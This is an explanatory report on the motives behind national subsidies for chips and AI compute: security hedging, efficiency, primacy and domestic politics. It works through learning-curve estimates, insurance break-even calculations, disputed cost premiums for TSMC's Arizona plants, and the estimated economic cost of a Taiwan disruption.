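# Security hedging and efficiency as motives for national investment in AI and chips

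## Why states pay for chips and AI at home: the possible motives

Governments in North America, Europe and East Asia pay firms to make computer chips, and to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), within their borders. Economists call this industrial policy, meaning government action that favours chosen firms, sectors or regions. Some officials say they want protection against the loss of foreign supply, others want cheaper or more competitive industry, and others want power over rivals. These reasons matter beyond the budget because other governments have to guess why a chip plant is being built.

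One American subsidy shows how hard it can be to guess a state's motive. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other firms design. The US government awarded it $6.6 billion towards plants in Phoenix, Arizona, under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that set aside about $39 billion for chip plants, according to Huang, in *Onshoring Semiconductor Production*. Biden (2024), in *Statement from President Joe Biden on CHIPS and Science Act Preliminary Agreement*, presented the deal both as a step towards making 20% of the world's leading-edge chips by 2030 and as a way for workers to find good jobs without leaving their hometowns. In March 2025 TSMC added $100 billion to its plans, and President Trump called the investment "a matter of economic security", as reported in Fortune's *TSMC will spend $100 billion to expand chip manufacturing in U.S* (2025). By July 2026 the plan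 had grown to $265 billion and 12 facilities, and the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST (2026), tied it to "U.S. technological leadership". In December 2026 Trump broke ground on another phase, which the White House announced in a release headlined *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026).

TSMC's Arizona site has been described as insurance, a bid for markets, a jobs programme and a bid for dominance. The figures given for it also differ. *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion* (Cirrone, 2026) gave $265 billion and 21,000 jobs a week before the ceremony. The White House afterwards gave $365 billion and more than 100,000 direct jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026).

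### The chip supply chain

Part of the difficulty is technical, because nobody makes a chip in one place. Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, describe a supply chain in which different firms, usually in different countries, each do one step.

Chip production starts with companies such as Nvidia, Qualcomm and Apple, which design the circuits but own no factories. They rely on design software from two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, and from the German firm Siemens EDA. Five companies dominate the market for the manufacturing tools that factories need. Three are American, one is Japanese and one, ASML, is Dutch. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. The United States has 47% of the equipment market, Japan 26% and the European Union 18%, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply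 chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025).

Fabrication turns the design into circuits on a silicon wafer. Leading-edge chips are made with the newest manufacturing processes, and mature chips with older, cheaper ones. A leading-edge plant, or "fab", costs more than $20 billion. The US share of world fabrication capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020, and Evertiq now puts it at 10%. Taiwan has 18%, only slightly more than Japan and South Korea, which have 17% each. But War on the Rocks (2025) estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips.

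Memory chips store data, while logic chips process it. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. In packaging, workers and machines cut up the finished wafer, test the pieces and enclose them for use. This takes many workers, and American firms began moving it to Asia in the 1960s. The United States and the European Union now each have 3% of the world's packaging capacity.

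AI compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, depends on all these steps, so a country can have a leading-edge fab and still be unable to build an AI processor. Dan Kim, a former chief economist of the US office that awards the chip subsidies, gives the example of an Nvidia processor in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*. It combines American technology with Korean and American high-bandwidth memory, TSMC fabricates it in Taiwan, and another site packages it. Large models move so much data between processor and memory that fast memory, dense packaging and optical links limit performance as much as transistor size does. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes $874 million in proposed American awards aimed at these limits, including up to $300 million for optical data transfer and up to $245 million for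 AI memory.

### Chokepoints as leverage

When very few suppliers control a step in a supply chain, a state with power over them can deny that step, called a chokepoint, to others. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the standard account of how states come to hold chokepoints. In this account, firms seek only efficiency, but the networks they form grow unevenly, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections and because large scale cuts costs. A few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub can then watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or shut an adversary out, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

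Besides authority over the hub, a state needs laws and agencies through which it can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with SWIFT and the internet. Through SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could both gather information and cut off whole countries. Over the internet, Washington could gather information but had no institutions for expelling other states. States also can't exert this kind of control over the oil market, because it has too many sellers to have a hub.

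The 2019 article discusses chips only briefly, but they fit its conditions well. In 2019 Japan tightened export licensing for chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The Korean firms responded by developing more suppliers at home, and Japan restored the old terms in 2023, according to Bean and Kuehn's *Building Resilient Supply Chains*. China has restricted exports of gallium and germanium in response to American export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods, software or technology abroad. Farrell and Newman write that Washington's initial decision to exclude ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm, from global supply chains appears to have pushed Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Such pressure gives the target a reason to pay for a substitute, and gives every country watching a reason to want a chokepoint of its own.

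### The motives

The **efficiency motive** is the aim of producing at lower cost, raising productivity or winning profitable markets. Chips attract governments on these grounds because production costs fall as firms gain experience. Bown and Wang cite a finding that DRAM unit costs fell 20% with every doubling of cumulative output between 1974 and 1992. At that rate, a firm that has made eight times as many chips as a newcomer produces at about half the newcomer's cost (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). A subsidy that raises a firm's early output might therefore give it a lasting lead. Governments are also attracted by clusters like Silicon Valley, where firms share workers, suppliers and ideas.

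A **security hedge** is government spending meant to limit the loss if foreign supply stops, at a higher cost in normal times. It conflicts with the case for clustering production, because it means paying to spread production out. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* recommends such an "insurance policy" for the United States: a realistic degree of home production, open to firms from partner nations. The hedge is meant to provide **supply resilience**, the ability to keep supply going, or restore it quickly, after a disruption. Resilience can come from home plants, but also from allies, stocks or several suppliers. **Autarky** is the extreme form, in which a country produces everything it needs.

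The **primacy motive** is the aim of gaining a lasting military or political advantage over rivals. It need not involve building much. Kim told ChinaTalk that if security meant having the greatest power to escalate, a state would find the step in the supply chain where others are most vulnerable and dominate it, rather than seek a complete supply chain.

A fourth explanation is **domestic politics**, in which jobs, regional interests and lobbying drive the spending and security is the justification. The industry has a long record of asking for help. Micron licensed technology to Samsung in the early 1980s, then petitioned for tariffs against Korean memory in 1992. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, estimated in 2020 that running a fab cost 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea, and attributed 40–70% of the gap to foreign subsidies, though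 Bown and Wang caution that the association is not impartial. The chip shortage of 2021 also mattered politically because it halted car plants and sent workers home in the United States and Germany. But the shortage was mostly of mature chips, and Congress required the subsidy office to spend a minimum of only $2 billion on those. The shortage may have helped win votes for the law, but it does not explain where most of the money went.

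### Resilience is not self-sufficiency

Self-sufficiency and resilience are easy to confuse because both call for plants at home. Self-sufficiency is the share of its own consumption that a country produces. Resilience has more to do with time. Kim suggested measuring economic security (the protection of an economy against coercion, cut-offs and the loss of critical technology) by "time to recovery", which is how long supply takes to return to normal after a war, an earthquake or a surge in demand.

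When a buyer loses one fab and moves the order to another, engineers have to establish that the new fab can make that particular product. Kim puts this at two to three years for a power-management chip or a graphics processor. If the country has no suitable fab, somebody must build one first. A modest plant at home that already runs the right process and has some products approved saves the construction time and much of the learning time, even if it meets only a small share of demand in an ordinary year.

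The two measures can give opposite results. In February 2021 a winter storm in Texas knocked out domestic chip plants run by Samsung, Infineon and NXP around Austin, which deepened the American shortage. In April 2024 an earthquake struck Taiwan, the industry's most feared concentration of production, and TSMC was soon fully back at work. Memory chips are a different case because the three big makers' products are roughly interchangeable. Kim was therefore content to leave much of that supply with allies, but he thought it unwise to get most logic chips from a place as exposed as Taiwan.

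For this reason the subsidy office avoided production targets. Kim said a target turns the conversation to self-sufficiency and then to autarky, and $39 billion could not have ended the country's dependence on China and Taiwan anyway. The current Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has by contrast given a self-sufficiency figure. He said on 6 December 2026 that American-made chips would cover half of domestic consumption, up from below 2% when Trump took office, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand* (2026). The figure does not show how fast anyone could replace the other half.

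Time to recovery also has a weakness. In the same ChinaTalk interview, the historian Chris Miller objected that a state that prepares only for peace may have to give way early in a crisis. Unlike a storm, an adversary can prolong the disruption for as long as it is willing to accept the harm to itself.

### What each motive would look like in practice

Governments can easily claim a motive in a speech, so their conduct is usually better evidence. If the motives really differ, they should lead governments to act differently in at least seven ways.

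| Test | Efficiency | Security hedge | Autarky | Primacy | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost tolerated | What later profits or savings can repay | A limited premium, in proportion to the likely loss | Almost any | High where it widens the lead over a rival | High if local firms and workers benefit |
| Choice of chip type | Whatever sells at a profit | Chips whose absence would stop the most production, often mature ones | All types, plus tools and materials | Leading-edge chips, AI compute, chokepoint steps | Whatever favoured employers make |
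| Foreign owners and allied suppliers | Welcome if they are the best | Welcome if their plants are in safe places | Unwelcome; home firms replace them | Welcome if they help to constrain the rival | Owners welcome if they hire locally; imports less so |
| Stockpiling | Ordinary business stocks | Stocks of inputs that are slow to replace | Large stocks until home output takes over | Large stocks ahead of a confrontation | Little, since stocks create few jobs |
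| Exports | As many as possible, to any buyer | Normal trade, with home buyers first in a crisis | An afterthought | Denied to rivals, or sold to keep them dependent | Sought for the sake of jobs |
| Military use | Incidental | Assured supply for existing defence needs | Entirely home-made | Central, including new capabilities | Mainly a justification |
| When foreign supply becomes available again | Buy from the cheapest source | Buy abroad, but keep a minimum at home | Keep imports out | Keep investing to hold the lead | Keep the plant open while it has political backing |

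No single row is enough to identify a state's motive. Tolerating a high cost is evidence against efficiency but is consistent with all the other motives. Stockpiles are ambiguous too, because a buyer that fears a cut-off hoards in much the same way as a state that expects to provoke one. Bown and Wang note that export controls under the first Trump administration set off a wave of chip hoarding in China. Exports can mislead in both directions. Kim raised the possibility that selling some AI chips to China preserves American leverage, because losing access to a product hurts only a customer that depends on it. This ambiguity can feed a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe.

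Any military that uses chips would want a safe source of them, whether or not it sought superiority, so military involvement alone does not reveal a state's motive. Albon (2024), in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*, reports on a programme to create production capacity for the specific needs of the armed forces. A better indication of motive is whether the money secures chips for existing needs or pays for capabilities that a rival cannot match.

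Two rows of the table best distinguish a hedge from autarky. The first is openness to foreign owners. The Arizona plants have a Taiwanese parent, which is clear evidence against autarky. The second is how a state behaves once foreign supply returns, which can take years to observe. Japan took four years to restore South Korea's licensing terms, and most of the big subsidy programmes date from the 2020s and have not yet reached that point.

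### Competing readings and mixed motives

Observers have defended most of these readings. The Hoover Institution wants the American programme to be insurance. The Diplomat's *Are Semiconductors a National Security Issue?* (2022) calls the security view of chip manufacturing mistaken. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, expected "a very expensive exercise in futility", mainly because of the cost of producing in the United States. Cytera welcomes the newer awards because they seek "enduring leverage in AI compute", which is closer to primacy, though he also wants Washington to work with allies and stop trying to make everything itself. On China, Bown and Wang think the government wants both self-sufficiency and technological leadership. Its *Made in China 2025* plan set targets for Chinese chip firms' share of the home and world markets. Insurance could explain the home-market target but not the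 world-market one, which points to efficiency or primacy.

More than one of these explanations can be true. A law needs votes, and a chip plant can appeal both to legislators who worry about Taiwan and to others who worry about factory towns. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) traces the CHIPS Act to pandemic shortages and inflation, fear over Taiwan, and a wish for economic revival at home. The subsidy office then scored each application on added capacity, new capability, effects on competition, and how critical the end use was.

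Motives also differ from one part of a government to another. The US Treasury gives a tax credit to any firm that builds, while the Commerce Department chose among rival applicants. National security officials asked Kim whether the money could end reliance on China and Taiwan, and he said it could not. His office and the officials who run export controls had no formal channel for coordinating their work. The defence department has its own projects, including a loan to the chipmaker Wolfspeed for national security uses, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Department of War dishes out $1.5 billion loan commitment*. A foreign analyst would therefore reach different conclusions about US motives depending on which office they studied.

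Regions and firms have their own reasons. *President Trump speaks at TSMC groundbreaking ceremony in north Phoenix* (Corrado, Pardo and Spector, 2026) opens with local leaders and thousands of new jobs. Taiwanese suppliers told Kim to come back when Arizona had a third fab, because until then it was more profitable for them to export from Taiwan. Taiwan wants to keep its lead in advanced chips and the protection it believes that lead provides, which War on the Rocks calls its "silicon shield".

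The relative weight of each motive is clearest when money is short. Kim's office had to ask whether a useful volume of TSMC's 28-nanometre production, a mature process, was worth more to the country than one more fab at 3 nanometres. A planner who cared only about recovery time might well choose the older process, while one who wanted an AI lead would choose the newer. The wording of a law can also decide which projects get funded. Projects to make chip materials largely missed out, although any security hedge would need them, because they did not qualify for the tax credit and the office would have had to cover about 40% of their cost itself.

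## Economic models: when paying more for home supply makes sense

Chips from a subsidised home plant usually cost a country more than imports would. Economists have two main arguments for paying the difference anyway. The efficiency argument is that the extra spending is an investment that later brings lower production costs or profits. The insurance argument is that it protects the country against losing access to imports, much as fire insurance protects a household, even though the money may never be recovered.

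### Learning by doing and spillovers

The efficiency argument begins with **learning by doing**, the fall in unit cost as cumulative output grows. Engineers find many of the faults in a chip process only by running it, so each batch helps to make the next one cheaper. Economists usually write this as

c = c₁ × H^γ

where c is the cost of making one more unit, H is experience (in the simplest version, everything the plant has made so far), c₁ is the cost when H equals 1, and γ is a negative number. Every doubling of H multiplies the cost by 2^γ. The learning rate is the share of cost saved per doubling, or 1 − 2^γ. With γ at −0.32 it comes to about 20%, the rate that Bown and Wang cite for memory chips. A new plant doubles its experience quickly and an old one may need years, so most of the saving comes early.

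A steep learning curve does not by itself justify a subsidy, because a firm that keeps all the benefits of its own learning already has reason to produce the right amount (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*). It can sell cheaply at first and earn the money back later. Morris Chang, who later founded TSMC, did this at Texas Instruments in the late 1960s. He recalled cutting prices every quarter "even when the market did not demand lower price" in an interview quoted in a set of slides on the same research (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2025, *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*).

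Public funding is easier to justify when what one firm learns spreads to others, since no firm will willingly pay for lessons that its competitors get free. Knowledge spreads when engineers change employers, and when ASML solves a problem with TSMC and then sells the improved machine to TSMC's competitors. Some governments have spread knowledge deliberately. The US armed forces, which bought 72% of all integrated circuits made in 1965, required their contractors to share technology. Taiwan set up a public pilot plant with the American firm RCA in the 1970s and later passed the results to private companies, including TSMC. The Bush Center's *The Do’s and Don’ts of industrial policy* lists growing demand, room for productivity gains and large spillovers as the marks of an industry worth supporting, and rates chips well on all three.

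### Strategic trade theory

The efficiency argument can also rest on profits. In the 1980s the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed that when a few firms share a very profitable market, a subsidy can shift profits from foreign firms to home ones. This is the core of **strategic trade theory**.

Suppose the market for a new type of chip can support only one profitable plant. A firm that builds alone earns $10 billion, but if a home firm and a foreign firm both build, each loses $1 billion. If the home government promises its firm $2 billion to build, that firm profits whether or not its rival builds, so it builds. The foreign firm stays out because it would lose money. The home country gains $10 billion overall, since the subsidy only moves money from its taxpayers to its own firm.

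But if both governments promise $2 billion, both firms build, and each country ends up $1 billion worse off than if it had stayed out. A government that is sure its rival will pay is better off keeping its money. The first government to commit therefore has the advantage, which gives every government a reason to hurry.

Chipmaking does offer large profits for countries to compete for. In the third quarter of 2026 TSMC kept 66.4% of its revenue after production costs, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a transcript of its earnings call. But to apply the theory, officials must know the size of the market, the rival's costs and the rival government's plans. Critics cited by the Bush Center say planners generally lack the expertise even to pick the right firms. Goldberg and colleagues also find that policymakers use the profit argument less often than other arguments.

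### Estimates of learning, spillovers and subsidies

Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale and four co-authors first issued their study in 2024 and revised it in February 2026. They used a survey in which "fabless" firms (chip designers without factories) reported the price, quantity and features of the wafers they ordered. The survey has 17,089 responses from 2004 to 2019 and covers about a fifth of the wafers made for such firms. They left out memory chips.

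The survey records prices but not costs, so they had to infer the costs. They first estimated how readily buyers switch suppliers when prices change, which shows how large a markup a foundry (a firm that makes chips to order) could charge. They then allowed for a foundry's incentive to sell cheaply now in order to learn. What remained of the price was their estimate of cost, and they explained it by wages, the complexity of the chip, the date, the technology, the country and experience. They defined experience as

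H = 1 + own output of this technology + α × own output of other technologies + μ × other countries' output of this technology

with all outputs counted from the start. Their estimates are −0.36 for γ, 0.18 for α and 0.14 for μ. Doubling H therefore cuts costs by about 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 28%. A wafer made abroad teaches a foundry about a seventh as much as one it makes itself. But the rest of the world has often made more than seven times as many, so the foreign lessons can outweigh its own. This matters most to latecomers, which start with no output of their own.

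The evidence for learning across borders comes mainly from the prices at which latecomers enter. When Taiwan and Japan began making 90-nanometre chips, their prices started high and fell fast. China entered later at a much lower price, which then fell slowly. Its low starting price makes sense if it had already learned from others. When Goldberg and colleagues instead assume that foundries learn only from their own output of a technology, the estimated learning rate drops to 4.5%, because China's flat prices look like a failure to learn. They cannot rule out that early Chinese subsidies produced the same price pattern, but they note that latecomers in other countries also started low.

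The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. In their October 2025 slides, Goldberg and colleagues gave a learning rate of 44%, twice the figure they published four months later, and a μ of only 0.05.

The study also adds up the support that governments announced between 2010 and 2022. China's total was by far the largest in dollars, but South Korea committed more relative to the size of its economy, at $51 for every $1,000 of yearly output compared with China's $42. The economists also used the price survey to look for production subsidies. They treated any cost advantage over Taiwan that remained after accounting for wages, experience and other factors as a sign of subsidy. This advantage was 6.8% in Japan, 6.6% in South Korea, 6.3% in China and 4.3% in the United States. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China's support is not exceptional on either measure once market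 size is taken into account.

Both measures are rough. The Chinese total relies on a market research firm's estimates of provincial spending, and nobody outside the firm knows how it made them. Most of the South Korean total comes from a single $72 billion programme announced in 2021. The cost advantage could reflect any unmeasured factor that lowers a country's costs, and the survey ends before the subsidy boom of the 2020s. Still, China came third of six in both the October and February versions, while Europe fell from second to fifth. The comparison weakens the claim that Chinese support is abnormal for so large an economy. But it does little to reassure foreign competitors, who lose customers because of the total amount of support, not its share of Chinese output.

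### What learning implies for a subsidy race

A subsidy in one country takes customers from foundries elsewhere, which Goldberg and colleagues call the "market-stealing effect". It also lowers prices for chip buyers everywhere, and some of the extra learning reaches the foundries that lost customers. When several governments subsidise at once, the result depends on whether these benefits outweigh the market-stealing effect. Since costs fall fastest at the start, spreading early experience over several countries could raise world output and weaken dominant firms, making the subsidy race a "race to the top". This is still a hypothesis. In February 2026 the economists were working on a simulation of two competing governments but had no results to report.

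The hopeful outcome also requires knowledge to cross borders. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. South Korea's three big chip groups formed 22 alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985. Firms can refuse such deals, and governments can forbid them. Where export controls block the exchange, each side gains less from the other's spending, and more of the effect comes from market stealing. The same subsidies could therefore help both sides when two allies pay them, but be largely wasteful when the United States and China do.

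### The insurance calculation

Learning also helps create the danger that a security hedge is meant to guard against. As producers gain experience, their costs fall and they win more orders, which gives them more experience, until a few firms in a few places make nearly all the output.

The following figures are illustrative. A home plant costs a country $3 billion a year more than importing the same chips. If foreign supply stops, the plant prevents $100 billion of losses. It breaks even when

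yearly chance of a cut-off × loss prevented = extra cost per year

which here means a chance of 3 ÷ 100, or 3% a year. Over ten years, that adds up to roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one cut-off.

A stockpile would cost $1 billion a year and prevent $40 billion of losses, so it breaks even if the yearly chance is 2.5%. The plant would cost $2 billion more a year than the stockpile and prevent a further $60 billion of losses, so the extra spending is worthwhile only if the yearly chance is above 2 ÷ 60, or about 3.3%.

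| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Net yearly value of the stockpile | Net yearly value of the plant | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$0.6 billion | −$2.0 billion | Neither |
| 2.5% | $0 | −$0.5 billion | Stockpile, which just breaks even |
| 3% | $0.2 billion | $0 | Stockpile |
| 3.3% | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | No difference |
| 5% | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | Plant |

At a 3% risk, the plant pays for itself, but the stockpile is the better purchase. A government that believes the risk is 3% and still builds the plant probably wants something from it besides insurance. Or it may just be cautious, as people are when they pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin.

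The calculation should count only the loss that the plant itself prevents. In 2025 wafers from TSMC's Arizona plant still went to Taiwan for cutting, testing and packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*. If this dependence on Taiwan halved the loss prevented in the example, the break-even chance would double to 6%. TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) reports that TSMC has since begun preparing a packaging plant in Arizona.

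The calculation also assumes that building the plant does not change the chance of a cut-off. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) describes public anxiety in Taiwan that moving advanced production abroad could weaken the island's "silicon shield". If it does, the American hedge makes the cut-off it insures against a little more likely.

### How much more a home plant costs

Estimates of the extra cost in Arizona range from under 10% to well over 100%, and nearly everyone who offers one has a stake in the figure.

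TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July 2026 that building a fab in the United States costs roughly four to five times as much as in Taiwan. TSMC bargains with governments over subsidies and with customers over prices, so it gains from stressing its costs. Dan Hutcheson of the analysis firm TechInsights gave a low estimate for production, telling Flaherty of eeNews Europe that processing a wafer in Arizona costs TSMC less than 10% more. American wages are far higher, but the plants are so automated that labour makes up under 2% of the cost. TechInsights has a commercial interest too, because a low estimate suits the chip buyers to whom it sells a cost model. TechInsights says they use the model "to put their foundries to task about wafer prices", as quoted by hist78 in *TechInsights*, a post on an industry forum.

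Other estimates fall in between or far above. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable* lists a premium of 5–20% from Lisa Su, the head of AMD, which buys chips from the plant, and up to 30% from the investment bank Macquarie. It also gives an estimate from SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel and colleagues work, of $16,123 per wafer in the United States, 2.4 times the $6,681 in Taiwan. Macquarie and SemiAnalysis both sell analysis to investors, who have financial stakes on both sides of the question.

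These people are partly measuring different things. Huang was talking about the cost of building a plant, and Hutcheson about the cost of processing wafers in one. Construction costs enter the cost of a wafer through depreciation, the part of the investment that a firm charges to each year's output. Wccftech puts depreciation per wafer at four times the Taiwanese level because American output is smaller, so this part of the gap should shrink as production in Arizona grows. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) similarly describes Chang's remark that a new American fab would cost 150% more as a rule of thumb for the first fab on a new site with an untrained workforce. The 10% figure is therefore probably more accurate for a large, established site and the higher figures for a small new one, and governments are mostly paying for new sites.

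TSMC expects its overseas plants to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. A firm with a 66% margin can bear that, and customers may pay part of the extra cost. Tom's Hardware mentions a rumoured 30% surcharge on American-made chips. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that prices depend on where the company makes the chips. TrendForce reports that the American subsidiary contributed NT$14.6 billion to TSMC's income in the second quarter of 2026. Subsidies and higher prices contribute to that profit, so it does not show that the extra cost has disappeared.

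TSMC opened an earlier US plant in Washington state in the 1990s. Chang had expected it to cost about the same to run as one in Taiwan, but Patel and colleagues write that it took four years to stabilize and that its profit margin on identical products stayed 20–25% lower. The Arizona plant has started better, with early yields (the share of chips that work) about four percentage points above Taiwan's. Patel and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, since Taiwanese engineers had already spent two years perfecting the process and the first products were small chips, which are easier to make.

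There is much less evidence for Europe and Japan. TSMC's margin forecast combines all its overseas plants. Its Japanese plant makes 28- and 16-nanometre-class chips for customers such as Sony, and its German plant will make similar chips for Bosch and others. A premium measured on 4-nanometre chips in Phoenix is a poor guide to the premium at either plant. Nobody outside the companies can estimate with much confidence what Japan or the European Union pays each year for this insurance.

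### How much a Taiwan disruption would cost

The most detailed recent estimate of the loss comes from Bloomberg Economics (2026), which puts the first-year cost of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output. South Korea would lose 23% of its output, Japan 14.7%, China 11%, the European Union 10.9% and the United States 6.6%. A year-long blockade would reduce output by 5.3% worldwide, 8.9% in China and 3.2% in the United States. According to The Public's *A potential war by China over Taiwan would cost the EU*, which draws on Bloomberg's figures, a war would hurt Germany more than the rest of Europe, reducing its output by around 14%, compared with 6.5% for France.

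The Bloomberg economists estimated how many chips would be missing and assumed that output in the industries that use them would fall by the same proportion. In a blockade, production would fall by 60% for smartphones and other advanced electronics, and by 30% in industries such as cars. They then traced the effects on suppliers and added the damage from lost trade and falling markets. Stockpiles would reduce the losses, while a lack of substitutes for the missing chips would increase them. In the most extreme case, with every chip-dependent industry shut down, a war would cost more than 15% of world output.

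The Institute for Economics & Peace estimates on its site Vision of Humanity that a blockade would cost $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output. The institute promotes peace, and it presents the cost as proof that a conflict would be untenable even for China. Its total is about half of Bloomberg's, yet it expects Taiwan's economy to shrink by nearly 40% in a blockade, whereas Bloomberg expects 12.5%. The 2021 chip shortage, a much smaller disruption, provides a check on both estimates. The director of the White House's National Economic Council said that it cost the United States 1% of its output, about $240 billion, according to Patel and colleagues. The White House favoured chip subsidies, so it had no reason to choose a low figure.

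A government can't put these totals straight into the insurance formula, because home plants wouldn't prevent the losses from closed sea lanes or a stock market crash, which make up much of the damage in a war. The blockade estimate suits the formula better, because Bloomberg attributes most of that loss to missing chips. In a blockade, the United States would lose 3.2% of an economy of about $30 trillion, or close to $1 trillion. If home plants averted a tenth of that, they would save roughly $100 billion, the figure in the example above. That would justify an extra cost of $1 billion a year if the yearly chance of a blockade were 1%, and $5 billion if it were 5%. Bloomberg calls the probability low but gives no number, so officials have to judge this most important input themselves, and they could reasonably differ by a factor of five.

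Some of the benefit would also go abroad. Bloomberg estimates that losing Taiwanese chips would put up to 1.9 million German cars at risk in 2026, but only about 1 million in 2030, because production of advanced chips is growing in the United States and Europe. American taxpayers are in effect paying part of the premium for German carmakers, which gives each government some reason to wait for its allies to pay.

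### Quah's tipping point

So far security has been a sum of money that a government can add to its other benefits. Quah (2025), in *Correlating Economic and National Security Under Intensifying Great Power Rivalry*, asks what happens as a government comes to care more about security relative to the economy. In the model of Danny Quah, an economist in Singapore, the government divides a fixed budget between two sorts of measure. "Industry-enabling" measures, such as subsidies for technology with both civilian and military uses, improve security and the economy together. "Industry-disrupting" measures, such as blocking foreign investment, improve security but harm the economy. The government tries to make this sum as large as possible:

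(1 − λ) × economic performance + λ × national security

The weight λ runs from 0, for a government that ignores security, to 1, for one that cares about nothing else.

When the government's level of concern, λ, is low, it spends its whole budget on enabling measures. A disruptive measure would hurt the economy and use up money that could have improved both the economy and security. This remains the best choice as λ rises, until a threshold at which the government suddenly adopts a substantial amount of disruption. Above the threshold, policy keeps changing as λ rises. Quah then supposes that two great powers each match the other's level of concern. If one crosses the threshold, both do, and both end up poorer without being safer. Near the threshold, a small reduction in concern would do a lot of good, so Quah thinks even small countries could help by nudging the great powers back below it.

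The paper is an early draft that contains almost none of its planned evidence, so the threshold is a theoretical possibility that nobody has yet shown in data. Whether policy jumps at the threshold or changes gradually depends on assumptions about the curves' shapes, including that each additional disruptive measure does less harm than the last. Quah also assumes that the two powers match each other. In the equations, higher spending by one country does not make the other less safe.

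Even so, the model is useful for inferring a government's motives. A chip subsidy that strengthens industry counts as an enabling measure, so a government with no security worries would still pay it. Above the threshold, spending on such measures drops because part of the budget goes to disruption. A large subsidy is therefore poor evidence of security worries, and a blocked foreign takeover is better evidence.

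### One subsidy, several reasons

The same ambiguity appears in the simpler insurance example. Suppose three governments each pay an extra $3 billion a year for a home plant. The first sees no risk of a cut-off but expects $3.5 billion a year in learning, spillovers and profits. The second expects none of these benefits but puts the yearly risk of a cut-off at 4%, which makes the protection worth $4 billion. The third expects $1.5 billion in economic benefits and puts the risk at 2%, which makes the protection worth $2 billion, so neither reason alone would justify the payment. An outsider who sees only the $3 billion cannot tell which motives each government has.

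Estimates of the premium for Arizona range from under 10% to 140%, which is too wide for outsiders to infer how much benefit, of whatever kind, a government must expect in return. An analyst who believes TechInsights' lower estimate will see a reasonable industrial investment, while one who believes SemiAnalysis's higher estimate will see a country paying heavily for safety or power.

### Underinsurance and protectionism

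Supporters of public spending argue that firms on their own insure too little against supply disruptions. A foundry that loses a month of production loses a month of chip sales, but its customers may lose the sale of whole cars, and the foundry has no reason to count those losses. A customer who pays extra for a second supplier has higher costs than its competitors in every normal year, and it may go out of business before the emergency comes. Goldberg and colleagues point to a 2022 model by Matthew Elliott, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Leduc, which suggests that this problem may justify permanent subsidies in complex supply chains. TSMC's expansion fits the argument. Patel and colleagues write that TSMC traditionally built new capacity only in response to orders, and that the real "customers" for its overseas plants are governments trying to spread their risk.

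One objection is that security can easily become an excuse for protectionism. Nobody can observe the chance of a blockade, so an industry can defend almost any sum by assuming a high enough chance. For example, a plant that costs an extra $10 billion a year and would prevent $100 billion of losses in a blockade is justified if the assumed chance of a blockade is at least 10% a year. The Bush Center adds that supporting one industry draws money, workers and investment away from others, which then shrink. Quah asks what evidence would show whether national security is guiding good policy or giving "cover for unsound practice".

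The case that firms underinsure is convincing for chips that few plants can make and many industries need. But a stockpile, or a share in a plant in an allied country, addresses the same market failure and may cost less. Officials who justify a home plant as insurance should be able to say what risk of disruption they assume, how much loss the plant would prevent, and why the alternatives fall short. If they reject the alternatives without giving a reason, they are more likely to be protecting home firms.

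## Theories of how states misread each other's investments

A government trying to work out why a rival is building a chip plant can mistake a precaution for a bid for power, or the reverse. Political scientists have studied both errors since the early Cold War, mostly in relation to weapons, but some now apply the same theories to trade and technology.

### The security dilemma

Much of this work builds on the American political scientist Robert Jervis. His *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each must protect itself. The dilemma is that many steps a state takes to become safer make other states less safe. States often lack options as harmless to others as putting bars on the windows of a house.

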